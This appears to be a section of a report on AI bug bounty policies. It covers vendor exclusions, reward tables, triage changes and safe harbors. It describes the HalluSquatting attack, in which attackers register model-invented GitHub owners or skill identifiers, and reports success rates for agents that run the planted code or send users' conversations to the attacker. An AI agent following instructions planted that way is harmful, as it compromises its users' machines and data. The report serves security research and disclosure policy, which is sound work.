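An ordinary hallucination doesn't fit anything on Microsoft's list well. If a model invents a Thursday meeting, the content is false, but nobody intended to deceive anyone. Microsoft says the list isn't exhaustive and calls this "an emerging space", so it could still investigate a serious case.

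Microsoft decides whether to investigate by considering how detailed the answer was, whether the information was already available, and how the user got it. It focuses on finished services that the public can use.

It refuses all reports of one category, child sexual abuse material, and its security team directs people to other reporting tools. This is clearly right, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime, as Longpre and colleagues point out. A bounty would also pay people to produce more of the material.

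Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes content issues and hallucinations in which the model "pretends to run arbitrary code". Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot to list the files on its server, and it prints a believable list. The researcher may think they have broken in, but the list is made up, so there is no security flaw.

A researcher might hope for public credit instead of money. A November 2025 copy of Microsoft's *Acknowledgements* page for AI safety had one entry, for David Noever of the company PeopleTec, dated January 31, 2025. Its stated purpose is to thank people who report vulnerabilities in AI services, so it may not cover every content issue. A page with one name isn't much of an incentive, whatever the reason for the short list. Few reports may have led to a fix, or Microsoft may credit people elsewhere.

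### How the rules compare with reported incidents

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' rules with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that journalists, researchers and users submit. Of 1,130 incidents up to December 2024, about 320 involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content (26%) and misinformation (15%) together made up 41% of these, or about 130 incidents. Only about 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems.

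The two percentages measure different things, since one is a share of incidents and the other a share of companies. The 5% also overstates vendors' reluctance because it includes the 96 vendors with no reporting channel. Of all 264 vendors, at most 9 (3.4%) explicitly accept model extraction and 10 (3.8%) accept prompt injection, even though vendors are supposed to welcome reports of these flaws. Better evidence of reluctance is that most policies that mention hallucinations or harmful output exclude them.

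The 41% is uncertain too. The database depends heavily on news reports, and Piao and colleagues warn that it probably overrepresents misinformation incidents. People who spread false stories want attention, which makes the stories easy to find, and journalists have political reasons to cover them. By contrast, a company may fix a security flaw quietly, and data theft through one may go unnoticed.

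A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If content incidents are *r* times as likely as others to enter the database, then

true odds = observed odds / r

An observed share of 41% means odds of 0.41 / 0.59 ≈ 0.69. If content incidents are twice as likely to enter, their true share is about 26%, and if they are five times as likely, it is about 12%. Nobody knows the right value of *r*, and it may be below 1 for some harms. For example, a job applicant whom a model ranked unfairly usually can't find out, and so can't tell a reporter.

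Famous companies also attract more coverage. OpenAI accounted for about a fifth of all company mentions and 26% of those about misinformation. The database counts incidents without weighing them, so one rude reply and a false medical answer shown to a million people could each count once. The figures show that the public complains about bad output far more than bounty rules suggest, but they don't measure how much harm that output does compared with stolen data.

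Piao and colleagues therefore recommend that vendors at least monitor content issues, through dedicated reporting channels and by watching how people use their products, but they don't argue for putting these issues in scope. They praise OpenAI's public reports on malicious use as a start, but want companies to share enough data for outsiders to measure the harm and work out where to set a threshold. It is reasonable to collect this data first, because vendors have to decide how bad an output must be to earn a bounty, and without data on harm they would be guessing.

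### Would paying help?

The best argument for paying for these reports is that a biased model may treat applicants unfairly at every company that uses it, while a biased person affects only one office. The people most likely to notice are often the applicants who are treated unfairly, and few of them hunt for bugs. Professional bounty hunters have little reason to look for such bias, since they can earn up to $20,000 for stealing a test user's data from a Google product but usually nothing for showing that a model ranks women lower.

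Vendors have some incentive to look for these problems themselves because bad publicity costs them money, but their staff can only test for harms they think of.

One argument against paying is that there is no agreed standard for what counts as harm or how to rate it. Longpre and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, the OECD and the AIAAIC collection each sort harms by a different scheme. Triagers at two companies could disagree about whether the same answer is biased or accurate.

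Bias is also hard to demonstrate. If an assistant rejects one qualified woman, that might be chance. If it recommends 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women, a researcher would need to test about 400 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A sensible rule would be to refuse single examples, which are endless, and pay for a measured difference that the program's own staff can check with a script.

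The comparison with spell-checkers helps vendors much less with hallucinations than with nasty content that a user requested. People would complain if a spell-checker changed the name of one drug to another in a doctor's note, and a false answer to an honest question is much the same. But the maker of a language model usually can't fix one false statement as neatly as the maker of a spell-checker could fix that one word.

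#### Twitter's 2021 contest

Twitter tried paying for bias reports in 2021. It had been cropping pictures with a saliency model, which predicts the part of an image that people will look at first. In October 2020, users complained that the model favored some groups over others, and Twitter's own tests confirmed this. On July 30 of the next year, the company opened what it billed as the industry's first bounty contest for algorithmic bias, according to Tech Brew (2021). Entrants received the model and the cropping code. Twitter named the winners about nine days later.

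| Award | What the entry found |
|---|---|
| First place | The model tended to prefer faces that looked slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned |
| Second place | In group photos it rarely picked people with white hair |
| Third place | It favored English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | It preferred emoji with lighter skin |
| Most generalizable | Adding a plain border around an image could prevent the cropping |

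The contest dealt with several of the objections to paying. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the scoring rubric as the hardest part to design. The rubric had to be specific enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms Twitter hadn't thought of. It gave different numbers of points to different kinds of harm, and judges also scored each entrant's explanation of why the problem mattered. Twitter then adopted the rubric for its internal reviews.

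Fixed prizes solved the problem of endless examples, since the total cost was $7,000 however many people entered. Several entries found similar harms. An ordinary bounty program would treat most of these entries as worthless duplicates, but they are useful in a study of bias because several independent tests that agree are better evidence than one.

The contest provides less evidence about whether paying leads to repairs. Twitter concluded that the model's biases probably came from data on where people look in pictures, which it couldn't simply patch. It had already begun showing whole pictures on phones in May, before the contest opened, because it had decided that people should choose how to crop their own photos. Removing a feature is an effective fix, but a company can't remove text generation from a chatbot, because that is the chatbot's main purpose.

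Twitter also chose an easy target. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* calls the cropping algorithm relatively unimportant and notes that anyone could already test it by posting pictures. Opening the system that chose which posts or advertisements people saw would have revealed much more. The five winners received an average of $1,400, which is modest pay for original research.

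Piao and colleagues found that some vendors introduced rewards in 2024 for reports of bias or misuse of generated content, but policies don't show what researchers found or what vendors fixed. The Twitter contest is therefore still useful evidence, because it shows that a company can judge and pay for reports of harmful output if it gives researchers access, defines the harm in advance and limits the budget. It doesn't show that the same approach would work for a general-purpose chatbot.

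### When a hallucination becomes an attack

Hallucinations can have a security impact. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack called HalluSquatting, in which an attacker registers a name that models tend to invent and waits for someone's AI agent to use it.

Programmers often ask an agent to download a project from GitHub. A project's address there consists of its owner's name and its own name, but people tend to remember only the second part. If someone asks for "sunflower", the agent can look up the owner or let the model guess. If the model often guesses the same wrong owner and nobody has that name, an attacker can register it and put a malicious copy of "sunflower" there. The agent downloads the copy, reads the attacker's instructions in it and may follow them. The hallucination lets the attacker deliver a prompt injection without knowing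 who the victim is or sending them anything.

#### How often models invented names

The researchers first asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, without tools, for the command to download each of 15 projects. They asked each model 100 times per project. For five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, the models gave the wrong address 0.9% of the time. For ten popular projects from 2025, they were wrong 92.4% of the time, probably because the old projects were in their training data and most of the new ones weren't.

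The averages for the new projects ranged from 72.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for two Gemini models. But an attacker can't use every wrong address, because some belong to real people and others are obvious placeholders. About 27% of the answers contained an owner's name that anyone could have registered, which is a better measure of the danger than 92.4%.

Looking the project up made a large difference. The researchers ran 1,500 tests with various wordings in Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the Cursor programming tool. Of these, 1,381 produced a usable address.

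| | Correct address | Wrong address |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| The agent didn't search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

Whether an agent searched depended on the model and the wording. Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time when a user told it to clone (download) a project. It searched 2% of the time and was wrong 98% of the time when the user asked it to print the clone command. In a separate test with the simple "clone" wording, Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 usable runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which searched much less, was wrong 71.5% of the time on average.

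The researchers found a similar problem with skills, add-ons that give an AI assistant new abilities. They tested OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, and two related products, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. All three can install skills from the ClawHub marketplace, which had more than 56,000. Each skill has a display name and a separate identifier, and the assistants often turned the display name into an identifier that didn't exist.

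With Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 attempts to install 14 skills. Together, the three assistants did so in 85 of 90 attempts to install three of the skills. In another test, the researchers asked for ClawHub's second most downloaded skill 40 times, using four models. None of the attempts installed the right skill, and 38 used the same unregistered identifier.

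#### How often the whole attack worked

An attack succeeds only if the agent fetches the attacker's copy and acts on its contents. The researchers ran 20 trials for each programming tool and 10 for each of the other assistants.

| Product | Model | Fetched the attacker's copy | Ran the attacker's code | Misused its own tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% | 25% | Not reported |
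| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | Not reported | 20% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 85% | 30% | Not reported |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 100% | 65% | Not reported |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 35% | 35% | Not reported |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 55% | 45% | Not reported |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
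| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| ZeroClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give success rates for the complete attack. "Misused its own tools" means the agent did something like send the user's conversation to the attacker without running the attacker's code. GPT-5.4 Codex ran the attacker's code less often than the Claude models because it inspected the skill's files first and sometimes refused.

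The samples in the table are too small to show whether Gemini CLI is safer than Cursor. Four successes in 20 trials give a 95% interval of about 8% to 42%, and even ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate of 72%. The tests of the programming tools also used a single popular project. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat read the attacker's files only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project.

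To protect real users, the researchers put ordinary copies of the original projects and skills online and added the malicious parts only on their own computers. This was responsible, but it meant they never tested whether GitHub or ClawHub would detect and remove a malicious version.

The attack could spread widely because one registration can reach everyone whose agent makes the same mistake. The researchers' title refers to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls together, but they didn't build one and their tests harmed nobody. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which draws on news coverage, still lists the attack, under the title *HalluSquatting Attack Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Spread Botnet Malware* (2026). Anyone counting such entries has to separate demonstrations from actual damage.

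Attackers have exploited other invented names. Several models kept giving the same nonexistent web address for a national postal operator's marketplace. According to Kumari's *What is AI squatting?*, someone registered the address 23 days after researchers noticed, then used a copy of the operator's site to collect card details and identity documents. In another case, AI-written instructions had spread the name of an invented software package to 237 programming projects. The Hacker News' *New HalluSquatting Attack Could Trick AI Coding Assistants Into Installing Botnet Malware* (2026) reports that security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered the name before any attacker did.

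### Ten companies reply

Spira and colleagues reported their findings to companies that make the models, the agents and the marketplaces. The replies below are all from 2026.

| Company | Its part in the tests | Date | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Hosts the projects | February 4 | Out of scope: people may use any available name, and the attack bypasses no GitHub control |
| Cline | Makes an agent | March 4 | Will consider warnings or other protections |
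| Cursor | Makes an agent | March 23 | Ineligible: the program excludes asking the AI to run untrusted instructions |
| Google | Makes an agent and its model | April 22 | Filed a bug; the product team will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | Makes models used in other companies' agents | May 6 | Out of scope: concerns the content of prompts and responses, with no verified impact on a covered service |
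| OpenClaw | Makes an agent | May 6 | Out of scope: the user installed the skill and therefore trusted it |
| Anthropic | Makes models used in other companies' agents | May 7 | Closed as "informative": excludes hallucinations, other companies' products and dependency hijacking |
| xAI | Makes a model used in another company's agent | May 7 | Out of scope: model issues should go to the safety team |
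| ClawHub | Hosts the skills | May 16 | Malicious skills would still have to pass its scans; considering reserved names and stricter checks |
| NanoClaw | Makes an agent | May 23 | Expected behavior: the attack stayed inside the agent's isolated environment |

ZeroClaw hadn't replied when the researchers wrote up the study, and they still planned to contact the makers of Windsurf and Copilot. Google's reply was the most favorable from a large company, but filing a bug doesn't commit Google to fixing it or paying for it.

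Anthropic and xAI also directed the researchers to other addresses. By the time of writing, the researchers had received no reply from the address Anthropic gave. In what looks like a standard message, xAI's safety team said that it would evaluate reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections and that security vulnerabilities belonged in the bounty program. An attack that begins with a hallucination and ends with stolen files could fit either description.

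#### Cause or effect

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all classified the report at least partly by its cause, treating it as a problem with a model's output, which their programs exclude. Someone who lost their passwords this way wouldn't call it a content issue. If an ordinary programming error had made the same agent download and run a stranger's code, a triager would have immediately recognized a serious security flaw.

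Microsoft judges prompt injections by their effect, as its employee Andrew Paverd explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024). The same approach would work for harmful outputs and hallucinations. A made-up book title would remain a content issue, while a made-up address that gives a stranger control of a computer would count as a security flaw. OpenAI's rules already make such an exception for output with a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the program covers.

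A flaw's effects show whether it is serious, but who should pay a bounty for it depends on which company could have prevented the harm. Some refusals to pay are therefore much easier to defend than others.

#### The vendors' side

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can fairly say that the researchers attacked other companies' products. The tests didn't include OpenAI's and Anthropic's own programming agents, Codex and Claude Code. A model maker can train its model to search more often, but it can't force Cursor to require a search before every download. Anthropic gave this reason along with two others, and it would have been enough on its own. The exclusion for hallucinations is a worse reason because it would also apply to an attack on Claude Code, where Anthropic controls both the model and the software around it.

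Cursor has less of an excuse, because it decides what its agent must do before downloading a project. Its rule also doesn't really describe the attack, since the users in these tests asked for a well-known project and the agent chose the untrusted one. The rule may be recent, because Piao and colleagues listed Cursor in 2025 among the vendors whose policies didn't mention AI.

OpenClaw's reply has the same weakness, because the user never chose the skill that the assistant installed. NanoClaw's case is stronger, because it runs each agent in a container that keeps the attacker away from the rest of the computer. But the container doesn't protect the conversation inside it, which the researchers sent to themselves in all ten trials.

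GitHub's position is more consistent than it first appears. In June 2026, the security company Bloom reported another attack that relied on registering an available GitHub name. npm, GitHub's service for distributing software packages, let maintainers publish updates to a package from a GitHub project. It identified the project by name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub also assigns, so if the maintainer renamed or deleted the project, a stranger could take the old name and publish updates to the package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that GitHub confirmed the flaw through its bounty program in three days and announced a change in October.

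In both attacks, the attacker was free to register the name. GitHub's own service wrongly trusted the name in the npm case, while another company's agent usually made that mistake in the HalluSquatting tests. GitHub can therefore reasonably accept the first and refuse the second. This reasoning doesn't cover Copilot Chat, which is GitHub's own product and ran the attacker's code in seven of 20 trials, but GitHub's reply discussed only its website.

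ClawHub relies on scanners to stop malicious skills. The study didn't test them, but other evidence suggests they aren't enough. In June, the security company Trail of Bits got malicious skills past several stores' scanners in under an hour, according to The Hacker News, and Spira and colleagues cite a count of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious projects on GitHub, some of which Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT found on their own and passed on to users. Those attackers made convincing copies of real projects instead of inventing names, so searching first wouldn't always have helped.

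Each company controlled only part of the problem, so it could easily refer the researchers to someone else. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, so a researcher has to contact every company separately. Piao and colleagues suggest that a company building on someone else's model should either forward relevant reports to the model's maker or tell researchers which model it uses. Forwarding would have saved Spira and colleagues some work, but the most useful change Spira and colleagues propose is for agents to search before they download anything. Of the ten companies that replied, only Google, Cline and ClawHub raised the possibility of changing a product, and none promised to.

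## How do the rules shape what researchers earn and study?

None of the ten companies that replied to Spira and colleagues about HalluSquatting offered them a reward. Salaried researchers can publish such a study anyway, but someone who lives on bounties has to consider in advance which findings a program will pay for.

### What the programs offer

The table gives the highest published reward for each kind of result. Microsoft's figures come from the October 20, 2026 version of its Copilot rules, Google's from the launch of its AI program in October 2025, and OpenAI's from the launch of its safety program in March 2026. 0DIN's page has no date.

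| What the researcher demonstrates | Google, AI program | Microsoft, Copilot | OpenAI, safety program | 0DIN, apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 | $20,000 if it counts as improper access control | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Stealing private data | $15,000 | $12,000 as information disclosure | $7,500 | $5,000 |
| Running code | Not listed separately | $30,000 as code injection | Not listed separately | $15,000 |
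| Extracting a model's secrets | $5,000 | $8,000 | $7,500 | Not listed |
| Manipulating a model's response in a way that harms someone else | Depends on the effect | $8,000 | $7,500 | Depends on the effect |
| A jailbreak that only the user sees | $0 | $0 | $0 | Bought as a model flaw |

Google's maximums apply to its flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps. SecurityWeek reports that the attack that earns $20,000 there earns $15,000 in a "standard" product such as AI Studio, and that data theft from the lowest tier pays up to $10,000. According to Expert Insights, bonuses can raise Google's top reward to $30,000. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's $7,500 is for severe flaws that the researcher can reproduce consistently and knows how to mitigate. OpenAI's ordinary security program pays far more for the most serious flaws.

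How a researcher demonstrates a flaw can change how much it earns. Suppose hidden text in a web page makes Copilot send a victim's chats to a stranger. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for this flaw as "inference manipulation", its term for changing a model's response, and up to $12,000 as information disclosure. To qualify for the higher amount, the researcher has to show that the chats got out, but doesn't have to guess the right label, because Microsoft pays the highest single award for which a report qualifies.

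0DIN usually pays less than Google or Microsoft for the same result, so it mainly appeals to people whose findings those companies refuse. OpenAI's products are an exception. 0DIN accepts reports of flaws in the Atlas browser and pays up to $15,000 if an attacker can run commands or take actions on other companies' systems, twice the maximum that OpenAI's safety program offers.

Only four of the 33 programs in which Piao and colleagues found public prices for AI flaws paid less for them than for other flaws. Twenty used the same scale for both, and nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity. The nine higher-paying programs often classed their AI products as "core assets", but none offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary flaws.

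### Microsoft's lower price for manipulating a model

When Microsoft's AI bounty started in October 2023, it covered three kinds of flaw: manipulating a model's responses, manipulating the model itself, and inferring secrets from its answers. A critical flaw of any of these kinds could earn a researcher $15,000, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. Microsoft raised its awards in November 2024, and that December it was offering up to $30,000 for inference manipulation. By 2026 that maximum had fallen 73%, to $8,000.

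Microsoft hasn't explained the cut or given its exact date. The program's revision history lists new types of flaw on January 21, 2025, and an updated award table on May 16, so the cut probably came on one of those days. Between those dates, Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) announced awards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws, which had previously earned nothing.

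The new types of flaw may partly explain the cut. Techzine reported in February 2025 that the program had grown from three types to 14, adding ordinary software flaws such as code injection. Before that, a researcher who used a prompt injection to steal data could claim a reward only under an AI category. Data theft now has its own category, so the reward for a complete attack has dropped from $30,000 to $12,000 or more, depending on what the attacker gains. The full cut applies to researchers who can show a serious manipulation but not a more valuable result.

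On September 16, 2025, Microsoft also removed "model manipulation", which includes poisoning a model's training data, from the award table. It said it did this to align the program with its severity classification for AI, which is puzzling because that classification rates some poisoning as critical. Perhaps Microsoft didn't want to pay people to try poisoning, since an outsider can hardly poison a public model without affecting its other users.

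The low payout applies only to Copilot. Microsoft still offers $30,000 for critical inference manipulation in its Dynamics 365 and Power Platform business software. Companies keep customer records in those products, so a successful attack could expose far more than one person's chats.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace assistant in which researchers found EchoLeak, had its own bounty table only from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only for participants in Microsoft's Zero Day Quest hacking event. Microsoft offered them up to $8,000 for inference manipulation. Anyone who found such a flaw in April had to rely on Microsoft's more general award rules.

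### What programs have paid in total

Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws by October 2025. It then paid $390,000 through its new AI program in the last three months of the year, according to heise online's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025*. Its total for AI flaws in 2025 was $890,000, or about 5% of all its bounties that year. These figures don't quite fit together, because $890,000 minus $390,000 leaves $500,000, more than Google had reported for the whole period up to October. The annual total may include payments for AI flaws from other programs, such as Chrome's.

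A large part of the money went to people Google had invited to its AI event in Tokyo. The figures that Google published for its 2025 events allow a rough comparison of what different subjects pay:

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Tokyo | 70+ | $400,000+ | About $5,700 |
| Cloud, Sunnyvale | 130 | $1,600,000 | About $12,300 |
| Las Vegas | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
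| Mixed, Mexico City | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |

A researcher equally good at both subjects would have earned more from cloud software, although one or two very large awards could account for much of the difference.

Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in the year to mid-2026, up from $17 million to 344 the year before, according to ITPro. The average per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Microsoft doesn't publish a separate total for AI. At the first Zero Day Quest, which concentrated on Copilot and cloud services, it received more than 600 reports and paid $1.6 million (Microsoft, 2025). At the next one, it received nearly 700 reports and paid $2.3 million.

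Averages like these make bounty hunting look like a more reliable source of income than it is, because they leave out everyone who earned nothing and a few people usually earn much more than the rest. Google's open-source program rewarded only 62 of 192 reports in 2025.

### Why researchers build the whole attack

A simple formula shows how the rules affect a researcher's choice of work:

expected pay per hour = reward × chance of acceptance / hours of work

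The numbers below are invented, except for the $15,000, which is Google's maximum reward for data theft. The two small rewards represent rare exceptions a program might make to its exclusions.

| Report | Reward if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Hours | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that produces a rude poem | $1,000 | 2% | 4 | $5 |
| An injection that makes an email assistant write odd text | $1,000 | 5% | 10 | $5 |
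| The same injection, shown to send a victim's emails to an attacker | $15,000 | 30% | 60 | $75 |

The second and third reports begin with the same weakness. The researcher who stops after ten hours can expect $50 in total, and the one who spends another 50 hours finding a way to get the emails out can expect $4,500.

That calculation assumes the researcher finds a way out. If only one attempt in four succeeds, expected pay for the full attack drops to about $19 an hour, still much better than $5. The two choices pay equally if the chance of success is one in 15. Someone else might also report the flaw first. If the extra work takes three weeks and the risk is 10% each week, the researcher has a 73% chance of still being first, which lowers the expected pay from the original $75 an hour to about $55.

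This is why researchers combine small flaws into one long attack, as Varonis did with the three behind SearchLeak. A full attack is also easier to triage, because nobody has to argue about what the flaws could lead to. But the vendor hears about the first weakness weeks later than it could have, or never if the researcher gives up. Meanwhile, another attacker may know the step the researcher is missing.

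A report with no victim can take up a researcher's time and then be marked "not applicable," which lowers their reputation on HackerOne. Some programs now limit submissions from people with weak records, so it makes sense for researchers to keep quiet about a strange result if they aren't sure it qualifies.

Microsoft's "In Scope By Default" policy provides indirect evidence that researchers had been ignoring flaws that earned nothing. After Microsoft began paying for serious flaws outside its individual programs, it received more than 300 additional reports, according to ITPro. However, some of those researchers might have reported the flaws without payment, and Microsoft's submissions were rising anyway.

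Some flaws go unreported partly because of pay and partly because some researchers don't know that reporting channels exist. Bounty rules have little influence on academics, who publish a great deal on adversarial examples and jailbreaks that few programs pay for. The rules probably most affect independent researchers who can easily switch to another kind of flaw.

### What researchers say about triage

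Piao and colleagues review earlier studies of bug hunters, which consistently found frustration with slow responses, disputes over severity and too little feedback. Academics described inconsistent procedures and sometimes hostility. Those studies mostly concern ordinary software, and Piao and colleagues say researchers still need to ask bug hunters about their experiences with AI flaws.

They do cite one early AI case, in which Boucher and colleagues found that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could fool several commercial language systems. The team reported this to the vendors, got little response, and found that most made no fix at the time.

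More recent evidence comes from published disputes. Mindgard complained that Google's reasons for refusal changed in the Antigravity case, and Russell's complaint about Copilot was about what counts as a vulnerability. In Brutecat's YouTube case, an objection and a second review led to a much larger payment. This suggests that contesting a decision can be worthwhile when the researcher has evidence the panel missed.

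These accounts explain how disagreements happen but can't show how common they are. A researcher with a grievance has a strong reason to publish, while one who was paid promptly for a dull flaw may have nothing to write about. A researcher may also keep a dispute private to stay on good terms with a vendor that pays well.

Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mentioned AI included commitments about communication, such as response times, compared with 31% of policies that didn't. The policies don't show whether vendors keep these commitments.

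### How AI-written reports changed the programs

An AI tool can produce a convincing report in minutes, but a triager may need hours to find out that the reported flaw doesn't exist. The tools also make reports longer. In November 2026, Google said the average report had tripled in length since 2023.

Several programs have responded by making reports harder to submit or less profitable:

| Date | Program | Change |
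|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | curl | Ended its bounty |
| May 2026 | GitHub | Tightened its standards and introduced merchandise in place of some cash rewards |
| July 27, 2026 | GitHub | Cut public rewards and limited reports from people without a good record |
| October 1, 2026 | Google, open-source program | Stopped taking reports of product flaws |
| October 20, 2026 | Microsoft | Cut awards for incomplete reports |

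Curl is a small open-source project whose software transfers data for a huge number of other programs. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the bounty after receiving seven AI-generated submissions within 16 hours, according to ITPro's *‘This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions’* (2026). He hoped that removing the money would "reduce the noise". This is reasonable for a project with few staff, but it also removes the reward for people who find real flaws.

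Google's pause doesn't affect its AI program or reports of supply-chain flaws, which concern how software is built and distributed, though some headlines suggest a broader pause. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but hasn't promised to reopen then. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* reports that maintainers of the Linux operating system were also overwhelmed, in their case by AI tools that found a record number of vulnerabilities. Triage can therefore become a problem even when the flaws are real.

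#### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub first tightened its standards in the spring, according to *GitHub will start paying some bug bounty hunters in swag* (2026). In Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026), GitHub security engineer Jarom Brown said that legitimate reports were increasing, but so were reports that lacked a working demonstration, described attacks that failed under scrutiny, or covered flaws already on GitHub's list of exclusions.

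In July, GitHub went further and moved its highest rewards to a private program. The old amounts below come from The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

| Severity | Public program before | Public program now | Private program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $617–$2,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $4,000–$10,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $10,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
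| Critical | $20,000–$30,000+ | $10,000 | $30,000+ |

Researchers qualify for GitHub's private program with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub (2026) wants people to "earn more by submitting better". Newcomers can make up to four initial submissions while they build a record on HackerOne.

Four tries are enough for someone with a clear, serious flaw, but not many for someone studying prompt injection, where a report may fail because the model behaved differently that day. A prompt injection researcher therefore has good reason to save the four tries for ordinary flaws, even if the prompt injections are more interesting.

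#### Microsoft's all-or-almost-nothing rule

Until October 2026, Microsoft graded Copilot reports as high, medium or low quality and paid $8,000, $5,000 or $2,000 respectively for a critical inference manipulation flaw. Microsoft (2026) now grades reports only as "Complete" or "Not Complete" and pays $8,000 or $800 for the same flaw. The lowest award for a critical code injection flaw fell from $10,000 to $3,000. Microsoft says it made the change to assess reports faster, and its announcement doesn't mention AI-written reports.

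A complete report must include a reliable and minimal demonstration, the conditions the attack needs, its impact, and a technical analysis that identifies the cause as far as possible. Microsoft judges completeness by what the researcher first submits. If a researcher spends ten more hours before submitting to make an incomplete report complete, and Microsoft accepts the flaw, those hours earn an extra $720 each.

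This rule conflicts with the rule that only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. A researcher who reports before finishing the analysis may receive only a tenth of the award, but one who finishes it first may receive nothing because someone else reported sooner. The choice is especially difficult for AI flaws, because nobody may know why one sentence worked on a model and another didn't, and an attack that works 30% of the time may not count as "reliable". The words "to the extent possible" let triagers be fair about the cause, but Microsoft's general list of requirements has no similar allowance for reliability.

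#### Competing with the vendor's own tools

AI also helps vendors find flaws before outsiders do. In July 2026, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model trained to find and repair vulnerabilities. In Google's tests, it found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, while the general version of the model found 47, according to The Hacker News. Vendors can run such tools on every code change and give them access to internal documents and test systems that outsiders lack.

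Outsiders who look for ordinary coding errors will therefore more often find ones the vendor already knows about. They may do better with attacks that depend on how several products work together, as the YouTube leak did. Prompt injections that steal data often work this way, so more researchers could turn to them. But researchers would have no new reason to report jailbreaks or biased answers that a program still doesn't pay for.

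## What protects researchers, and where can a refused finding go?

A researcher who studies jailbreaks or biased answers without expecting a bounty may still need permission. AI companies' terms of service often forbid getting around a model's safeguards, and computer misuse laws punish unauthorized access. A company can remove much of the legal risk by offering a safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action.

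Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mention AI (about 32 of 48) and 18% of those that don't (about 22 of 120). If the 96 vendors with no reporting channel also offer none, only about a fifth of the AI vendors in the study have a safe harbor. Mentioning AI may not cause the difference, since companies with experienced security teams are probably more likely both to mention AI and to protect researchers. Even when a policy mentions AI, its safe harbor may cover only ordinary security research.

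### What a safe harbor covers

If a researcher emails hidden text to their own test account and gets the vendor's assistant to forward a file, the safe harbor should cover the test as long as the assistant is in scope. If they send the same email to a stranger, or use the assistant to get into another company's calendar service, they may lose that protection and breach both companies' terms of service. Either company could then close their account without suing. Microsoft asks people testing Copilot to put "MSOBB" in their account names where possible, which identifies the accounts as research.

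A program can exclude a product or a type of finding. Researchers usually have no permission to test an excluded product. If they test a listed chatbot and find an excluded jailbreak, their protection depends on the exact wording of the safe harbor.

| Terms | What they protect | Would a harmless jailbreak test qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI statement | Good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" | Yes, on the company's own AI system |
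| HackerOne's older statement | Good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" | Only if a jailbreak counts as a security flaw |
| IBM's policy of February 2025 | Good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability" | Only if a jailbreak counts as a security flaw |
| GitHub's bounty terms | Accidental or good-faith violations of the bounty policy | Unclear |

HackerOne (2026) launched its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* on January 20 for companies that use its platform. A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith researchers from terms of service that would interfere with their work, but only "on a limited basis". It also promises not to sue or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sues them, the company will, on request, state that the research was in good faith.

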